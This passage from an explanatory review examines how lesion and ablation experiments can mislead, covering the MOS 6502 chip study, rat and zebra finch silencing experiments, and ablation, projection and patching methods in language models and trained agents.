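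## Lesions in a microprocessor, rats and songbirds

The researchers in the earlier experiments had no independent way to find out what an ablated component did, so they could not check the conclusions they drew from ablation. Neuroscientists have tested the method in two cases where a check was possible. In one, they damaged a computer chip that engineers understand completely. In the other, they compared the effects of silencing a brain area briefly and destroying it permanently.

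### Three games on one chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, are connected. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games.

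Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviours. They damaged the microprocessor's transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and counted a behaviour as lost if the chip failed to draw that game's first frame.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped all three games | 1,560 | 44% |
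| Stopped two games | 200 | 6% |
| Stopped one game | 186 | 5% |
| Stopped no game | 1,565 | 45% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that 186 of its transistors specialise in a single game. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". The transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. The rules of Donkey Kong are in a program that the chip reads one instruction at a time, not in the chip itself.

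Damaging a transistor can still stop only one game if the games use the chip differently. Suppose Donkey Kong has to subtract two numbers before it can draw its first frame, while the other two games only add at that stage. Of the three, only Donkey Kong would stop at startup if a transistor used just for subtraction were damaged. But the same damage would also stop a fourth game that subtracts at the start, and it might stop Pitfall a few seconds later. The transistor's function is subtraction, and it appears specific to Donkey Kong only because of which games the researcher ran and for how long.

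The 1,565 transistors with no effect could be misread in a similar way. Some may matter only after the first frame. Others may normally be on at the critical moment, so forcing them on would change nothing.

### A subtraction unit in a chasing agent

Ablation can produce the same mistake about social behaviour. Suppose one unit in a chasing agent computes the direction to a target by subtracting the agent's position from the target's. If the agent's only tasks are chasing a partner and visiting new tiles, removing the unit might stop the chase and leave exploration intact. The unit would then look social, even though the agent would also need it to reach a stationary object.

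A double dissociation doesn't prevent this mistake. If losing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and losing another stops only Space Invaders, the two form a perfect double dissociation. This shows that the games place different demands on the chip, but not what those demands are. It helps to test many tasks, as Han and colleagues did with language models, because an operation like subtraction is less likely to matter in many different social tasks and in none of the non-social ones.

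Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the experimenter also controlled the code the chip runs, for example by making it repeat one mathematical operation at every step. The equivalent for the chasing agent would be a set of small tasks that each require one operation, such as comparing two positions or remembering where something was. Each task would have one version with a partner and one with an object.

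Choosing components by their activity before damaging them would not solve the problem either. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel. Jonas and Kording examined five of them and knew from the chip's design that none was directly related to that brightness. They suspect the transistors were responding to differences between stages of the game. A probe for brightness could pick out such a transistor, and damaging it could stop the game, even though it has no direct role in setting the brightness.

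### How closely a chip resembles a trained network

Results from the chip may not carry over to brains or trained networks, because a few engineers designed the chip, whereas brains evolved and trained networks learn. Jonas and Kording accept that brains have more redundancy, and they advise caution about generalising from processors. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. Jonas and Kording still argue that the chip should be easier to understand than a brain, because it has only one type of transistor and no randomness, and an experimenter can record or alter any part of it.

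Trained networks share those advantages but tolerate damage much better than the chip. Damaging a single transistor stopped at least one game in 55% of cases, while Meyes and colleagues silenced 30% of a layer without affecting an agent's ability to balance a pole. Finding that one unit matters is therefore more surprising in a network than in the chip. However, Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, warn that causal experiments can be hard to interpret when functions are spread over a large network, as they are in most trained agents.

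A more important difference is that training adjusted the UCLA chaser's weights in a game that rewarded catching the explorer, whereas nobody designed the 6502 for Donkey Kong. The chaser could therefore have a unit that specialises in chasing, but the chip could not have a transistor that specialises in Donkey Kong. A language model playing a repeated game is more like the chip, because it gets the rules from the prompt and uses the same weights for recipes and arithmetic. The lesson of the microprocessor therefore applies more strongly to the language model than to the chaser.

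### Brief silencing and permanent damage

A brain can recover from damage, unlike the chip, which stayed broken for as long as a transistor was stuck. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) used this difference in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* to test whether silencing a brain area reveals its function.

Researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements. They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five rats. The rats' performance dropped sharply, and their paw movements became irregular. In five other rats, activating motor cortex neurons with light for as little as 50 milliseconds also disrupted the skill, although the same light caused no visible movement in a resting animal.

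In an earlier study from the same laboratory, rats with a destroyed motor cortex still had the skill when they returned to the task 5 to 10 days later. Those lesions were much larger than the estimated spread of the drug, so briefly silencing a small area did more harm than permanently removing a large one. The drug's effect therefore does not establish that the motor cortex produces the learned movement, though that would be the usual conclusion.

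According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the team found this discrepancy by accident. An injection had damaged one rat's motor cortex, so Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, decided to destroy that part of the cortex completely. Ten days later, with no practice, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

Zebra finches showed the same pattern. A small brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which controls the timing of the bird's song. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides started singing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. Five other birds received muscimol in Nif and typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without an HVC. Injecting the same dose slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage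 into HVC is unlikely to explain the change.

### Why the song failed and then recovered

Otchy and colleagues proposed that silencing Nif disrupts HVC, which then can't function normally. To test this, they recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in 4 of 11 birds. In these four, HVC's background activity fell sharply, then recovered over several hours. Some of their first songs after the damage were badly degraded, but by the second day their singing was back to normal.

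The pattern of HVC activity during song also returned to its earlier form. Most of this recovery happened overnight, when the birds weren't singing, so practice probably doesn't explain it. The more of Nif the current had destroyed, the more HVC's activity had changed.

The researchers also built a computer model in which HVC is a chain of neurons and each link triggers the next. For example, a neuron might fire when its input reaches 10, and receive 8 from the previous link and 3 from Nif. Without Nif, it receives only 8 and the chain stops. If the neuron's threshold then drifts down to 7.5, the chain runs again, although nothing has replaced Nif. Real neurons make similar adjustments to keep their activity near its usual level, which is called homeostasis.

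In the model, removing Nif made the song slower and more likely to break off early, and both effects faded as the neurons adjusted. The birds showed the same changes, but the researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could also explain the recovery. In rats, the circuits behind the skill were not known well enough for a similar test, so the evidence for disturbed downstream circuits comes from the birds.

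### Permissive and instructive roles

Otchy and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a behaviour can depend on a brain area. An area is instructive if it contributes essential information or computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. It is permissive if the behaviour fails when the area suddenly falls silent, even though the area supplies no essential information. *Permissive and instructive causality* compares a permissive cause to an open door, which lets people through without determining who they are, and an instructive cause to a billiard ball, whose speed and angle determine where the next ball goes.

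On this account, Nif is permissive for singing. Its input keeps HVC active enough to work, but HVC already contains the song. The same area can have a different role in another behaviour. Nif helps young birds learn to imitate a song, and rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever task.

### Recovery through another route

An animal may recover from a lesion because another area has taken over, so recovery doesn't always mean that the lost area was permissive. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, gives the example of eye movements, which two separate areas can trigger. Animals that permanently lose one of these areas have only temporary trouble, but the trouble lasts if they lose both. A researcher who tested only single lesions could conclude that neither area is important.

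Otchy and colleagues ruled out one version of this by withholding practice, since an animal can't relearn a task it isn't doing. But the animal might already have another way to do the task. The preprint *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this in thirteen mice that had learned to lick when they saw a faint pattern. The researchers used light to silence the primary visual cortex on a third of trials for six days, then throughout each session for six days, then on a third of trials again.

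Performance fell at first, then recovered under continuous silencing. The preprint's text and a figure caption give conflicting P values for how complete the recovery was on the first day. The final stage was the most informative because the possible explanations predict different results for it.

| Explanation for the recovery | Silencing a third of trials again |
|---|---|
| The visual cortex was permissive, and areas downstream have adjusted to losing it | No longer harmful |
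| The mice have permanently relearned the task using another area | No longer harmful |
| The mice normally use the visual cortex, and switch to another area only when it is unavailable for long | Harmful again |

The mice got worse again on the trials with silencing, which supports the last explanation. Homeostasis could still explain this if the downstream adjustment wore off whenever the visual cortex was active. It would then also have worn off between the continuous sessions, and the mice would have started each of those sessions badly, but Quintana and colleagues did not find this.

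The light reduced activity by only about 76%, so the mice might have learned to use the activity that remained. That can't be the whole explanation, because seven other mice recovered much of their ability after the researchers surgically removed their visual cortex.

A behaviour may also recover without neural activity fully returning to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons, which disrupted the birds' songs for 30 to 90 days. The original songs then returned, but some HVC activity remained abnormal.

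### Networks with frozen weights

Researchers normally keep a trained agent's weights fixed when they ablate part of it. If the agent still chases its partner afterwards, it can't have relearned the skill by changing its weights, although other parts of the network may compensate immediately. Brains can also compensate quickly. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which silencing a group of hippocampal neurons in mice made previously quiet neurons active.

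Frozen weights make the opposite error more likely, which is to mistake a permissive component for an instructive one. Ablating part of a network resembles injecting muscimol, because later layers suddenly lose an input they have always had. In a songbird, the resulting failure would disappear within days if the input were permissive. In a frozen network, it lasts throughout the test because the later layers can't adapt to the loss.

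A researcher can imitate homeostasis by hand. Suppose a unit in the next layer receives the input w·h + b, where w contains its weights and b is a constant called the bias. Removing direction d lowers this input by (w·d)(h·d). If m is the average of h·d in the intact network, raising the bias by (w·d)m restores the unit's average input. The result is

w·h' + b + (w·d)m = w·(h' + md) + b

The right-hand side is the input the unit would receive if the researcher set the component to its average instead of removing it. In the two-unit example at the start, increasing the bias by 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 would raise the ablated approach score from −1.08 to 0.52, the same score as setting the component to its average would give.

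If an agent stops chasing when the component is set to zero but chases normally when it is held at its average, the component was probably permissive, meaning that later layers needed its usual level but not its moment-to-moment changes. If the agent stops chasing in both cases, an instructive role is more plausible, though the changes might still carry something other than information about the partner.

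Retraining the agent would come closer to the rat experiment. A researcher could remove the component permanently and then train the agent briefly on exploration alone, so that later layers adjust without practice at chasing. If the agent then chased as well as it did before the removal, the original failure probably came from disturbing those layers. If it still couldn't chase, the result would be ambiguous, because exploration may not exercise the parts of the network used for chasing.

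An agent with frozen weights can also adapt through its memory. The Overcooked agent adjusted to a new partner halfway through an episode, and a language model in a repeated game can read its own earlier mistakes in the prompt. A score averaged over the whole episode could therefore hide a large initial effect of the ablation. Reporting the first few steps after the ablation separately would reveal it.

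## How replacement values and compensation distort ablation in networks

An ablation can mislead even when the network's weights are frozen, because the result depends on what value replaces the removed activity, what else the ablation removes, and how the remaining layers respond. Most of the experiments that exposed these problems used language models, several of them now old, but the same reasoning applies to any network.

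### Four replacement values

An experimenter who ablates a component has to replace its value with another. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another randomly chosen input. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) added optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant keeps the altered model's output closest to the intact model's.

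All four methods delete the same information, because none of the replacements depends on the current input. But a replacement can cause a second problem, which Li and Janson call spoofing. It may match the component's value in a different situation, so later layers respond as if that situation were the current one, or it may be a value those layers never received in training.

Suppose a unit in a chasing agent outputs 11 when the partner is near and 9 when the partner is far. The partner is near on three quarters of steps. The agent approaches if the unit's output is above 10.8 and explores otherwise. A second unit, in the next layer, halts the agent if the first unit's output falls below 5, which never happens in ordinary play.

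| Replacement | What the agent does | Steps on which it acts as the intact agent would |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches a near partner, explores when the partner is far | 100% |
| Zero | Stands still | 0% |
| Average (10.5) | Always explores | 25% |
| Value from a random step | Approaches on 75% of steps, wherever the partner is | 62.5% |
| Best constant (11) | Always approaches | 75% |

No replacement that ignores the partner can do better than 75%, so the lost information accounts for 25 points of the drop. The other 75 points lost under zero ablation come from the replacement value, which stops the agent from moving. In the last row, the best constant raises the approach rate from 75% to 100%, although the agent no longer responds to its partner. Counting approaches therefore isn't enough, and an experimenter would have to compare the rates with the partner near and far.

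Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and Mary gave an apple to" with the name John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Nearly nine tenths of the typical effect of zero ablation was therefore not due to missing information.

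Zero ablation also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method with one that swaps in activations from the same sentence with different names, which disturbs little else. Component rankings from this method had a correlation of 0.91 with those from optimal ablation, but only 0.59 with those from zero ablation. Optimal ablation has limits too, since it gives the smallest harm that any total removal can cause, and every available constant may still carry some misleading information.

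Later papers raise more doubts about using zero as a replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary and repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with averages. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that the components of a language model all write to a common stream of activations, so zeroing an irrelevant one can disturb relevant ones further on. With zero ablation, the researchers had to keep more components to preserve a model's performance.

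### Activations a network never produces

Replacing a component with a natural value doesn't guarantee a natural activation. Suppose a layer's activations always lie within distance 1 of the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that, for almost any shape of activation space, such patching eventually produces activations outside the natural range. They also tested three common methods, including difference-of-means directions and sparse autoencoders, on real models, and all three shifted activations away from their usual distribution.

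Some of these shifts are harmless because the next layer's weights cancel them out. Others activate units that normally output zero. Grant and colleagues built a small network that gives a positive score to class A and zero to class B. When they added the difference between the class averages to two class B activations, both scores became positive. In one of the two cases, the whole score came from a unit that outputs zero for every natural example of either class. The steering would look successful, but researchers would learn little from it about how the network normally recognises class A. The directions in the cheap-talk and sycophancy studies were also differences of averages, so their steering results could have the same flaw.

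The disturbance can also have no visible effect until the situation changes. In an extended version of the example, the altered network still chooses class A while a context signal is weak, but chooses a third class once the signal exceeds 0.75. The intact network never chooses that class while the signal is below 1. A chaser with a similar fault could pass a test on a fixed history, then fail in live play when it reaches an unfamiliar part of the board.

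Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty to their search for the subspace to swap. The penalty keeps each altered activation close to the average of natural activations with the intended content. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift without making the swaps less accurate. The researchers caution that a smaller shift doesn't guarantee that every silent unit stays silent, and they have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

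### Removing too much or too little

Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021. The researcher removes a grammatical property, such as part of speech, from a language model's activations and measures how well the model still predicts words. One control removes the same number of random directions. Another supplies the property as explicit labels, which should restore performance if removing the property caused the drop.

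Elazar and colleagues removed information about a property by training a linear classifier to detect it, projecting out the directions the classifier used, and repeating the process on what remained for up to 20 rounds. With 41 grammatical classes, this can require 820 projections. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares this procedure with two more selective ones.

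Mean projection removes one direction per class, from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations that gives every class the same average, so a linear probe can no longer tell the classes apart. It also leaves the overall average unchanged, which avoids the shift caused by setting a component to zero.

The table shows how accurately (in %) BERT, a 2018 model, predicted words after each kind of removal. The figures in brackets show its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. The intact model scored 94.1%.

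| Method | Grammatical relations | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

Repeated projection nearly destroyed the model's performance in the first two columns, but random directions did even more damage, so the drop is not evidence that the model uses those properties. The researchers projected out 779 directions for grammatical relations. The standard version of BERT has only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions would leave nothing. The original study found a clear difference for detailed parts of speech (12.3% against 56.5% for random directions), but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed more projections to remove the information.

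Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and removing the target directions did more harm than removing random ones in every column. As in the chaser study, this is a weaker test than it looks, because 41 random directions out of 768 contain, on average, only about 5% of the activation.

A breakdown by type of word gives better evidence of selectivity. Mean projection cut accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 88% to 21% and left accuracy on verbs unchanged. Restoring the labels for grammatical relations brought overall accuracy to 96.8% after mean projection and 87.1% after repeated projection. The 96.8% is higher than the intact model's score, so the labels may have supplied more than the ablation removed.

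Even a precise method removes whatever is correlated with its target. Suppose one unit in a chaser stores its own position x and another stores the explorer's position y. Both positions have a variance of 1, and their correlation during chases is 0.9. Projecting out the second unit leaves the first intact, but a probe could still use x to explain 81% of the variance in y. LEACE would prevent this by changing the first unit's output to x − 0.9y. This keeps only the part of x that can't be predicted from y, or 19% of its variance, so the chaser would also lose track of much of its own position. Recording activations while the two agents stand at unrelated positions would avoid this loss.

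LEACE can also remove too little. Suppose two units output (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the partner is on the left, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is on the right, with the two outputs in each pair equally likely. The average output is (0, 0) in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing. A later layer could still tell which side the partner is on by checking whether the two signs match.

### When later layers compensate

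An ablation can remove the right information and still have little effect on the output if later layers compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla language model (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023).

The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, ablation did less harm than the direct effect suggested, although it should do at least as much because it can also disrupt later layers.

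The difference arose because, after one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and some late layers of another type, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the loss. The larger a layer's direct effect, the larger the compensation, and at layer 23 this relationship accounted for 92% of the variance.

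If a layer adds 2.0 to a score, and later layers restore 70% of what is lost when it is ablated, the score falls by only 0.6. If they restored all of it, ablation would not change the score, even though the layer adds 2.0 in the intact network.

McGrath and colleagues contrast this with erasure, in which a later layer always cancels whatever an earlier one adds. Ablating the earlier layer then also has no effect, but only because the layer wasn't influencing the output in the first place. A null result is therefore consistent with both. One way to distinguish them is to ablate the component while holding the later layers at their values from the intact run. The score falls in both cases, but under erasure a later layer was already subtracting the same amount in the intact run. Another way is to ablate the component and its suspected backup together.

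Chinchilla compensates even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly silences units during training. An earlier group had suggested that networks learn to compensate because of dropout, but this can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks with backups, but they call this conjecture. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) have since studied compensation further.

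### Activating a dormant pathway

Compensation can hide a component that matters, and an intervention can also make an irrelevant direction look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units output (x, 0, x), and the network's output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but always equals zero.

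The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units equally. If the input is 1 and the researcher replaces the component along v with its value from a run where the input was 5, the hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping both units completely instead gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. The swap along v changes the output by using variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one, which makes v appear to carry the input to the output.

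Projection ablation can lead to the same error, as a calculation that is not in the paper shows. A probe can read x perfectly along v, so a researcher might well choose to ablate v. Removing the component along v turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is 0 for every input, so the direction looks completely necessary. Setting the component to its average instead doesn't help. If the inputs average 3, the output is 3 for every input, just as if the researcher had set the third unit to its average.

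Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. They trained a direction to change the model's answer by changing which name seemed to come first. Swapping the component along this direction in one layer's hidden units reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but swapping all the hidden units increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the main stream of activations passed the same test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

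### The published reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the method that found these directions, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such effects are facts about how networks represent information. Their main objection is that the third unit in the small network also fails the test, even though it carries the signal. By the test's definition, part of that unit's axis is disconnected from the output, because a change in the third unit can cancel a change in the second. Without this part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8.

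However, this calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as a swap along a subspace requires, restores the full output of 5. Rescaling also restores the full output for the misleading direction v, because a network with a single output has only one direction left after the disconnected ones are removed. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works. The GPT-2 layer is a fairer trial because it has 768 outputs.

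Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in GPT-2's hidden units changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so one that consistently shifts the preference by about half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The two groups agree on the measurements, and both found a direction in the main stream that changed the answer in 70% or more of cases in their own experiments.

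The dispute is partly about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their small network are artificial, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer would make v look like the genuine signal. But the whole-layer swap is hard to dismiss as evidence about whether an intact network uses a direction. If replacing everything in a layer doesn't move the answer towards the other name, the model probably doesn't normally get the information from that layer.

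Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turned this comparison into a general check. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the small network, swapping from 1 to 5 along v adds 4 to the output, swapping along (1, −1, 0)/√2 subtracts 4, and swapping the third unit adds 4, for a total of 4, which is the natural effect.

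Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to how researchers train the direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a direction trained to make the desired answer as likely as possible changed the output three times as much as replacing the whole input did. Across 14 models, directions trained instead to match the natural effect produced results close to it. They conclude that a larger effect is not, by itself, stronger evidence that a direction carries a concept.

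### The same problems in a two-agent experiment

The table shows how each problem could appear if a researcher altered the representation of the explorer in a trained chaser.

| Problem | What the researcher might see | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable replacement value | The chaser freezes or keeps pushing against a wall, even with the explorer out of view | Use the component's average, or its values from other moments of play |
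| Too much removed | The chaser can't reach a stationary object either | Find the direction from recordings where the agents' positions are unrelated |
| Compensation inside the network | Collisions hardly change | Hold later layers at their intact values for one step, and ablate likely backups |
| Dormant pathway | Inserting the "explorer near" component causes more pursuit than inserting the whole activation | Look for units that never switch on in intact play |

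Choosing an average is harder in live play. An average recorded during successful chases reflects steps when the explorer is usually close. If the ablated chaser loses the explorer, that average no longer fits the rest of its activation, and the mismatch could cause further errors. The researcher could record separate averages for steps with the explorer in view and out of view, but this would restore the chaser's information about whether the explorer is in view.

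The partner can also compensate. In a cooperative kitchen, an intact cook might deliver more soup when the altered cook stops helping, so the shared reward would barely fall. In the chase, the explorer might become easier to catch because the altered chaser moves in ways the explorer never saw in training. Replaying a fixed sequence of the partner's moves would remove this influence, and counting each agent's actions would show how much each contributed.

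Lorè and colleagues projected out no control direction in the cheap-talk games, and testing a different replacement value would be a simple first check. Their formula sets the component to zero, but its average over both kinds of message may be far from zero. If Qwen played steadily with the component held at that average, the alternation would have come from the unusual value rather than from the loss of the message's content.
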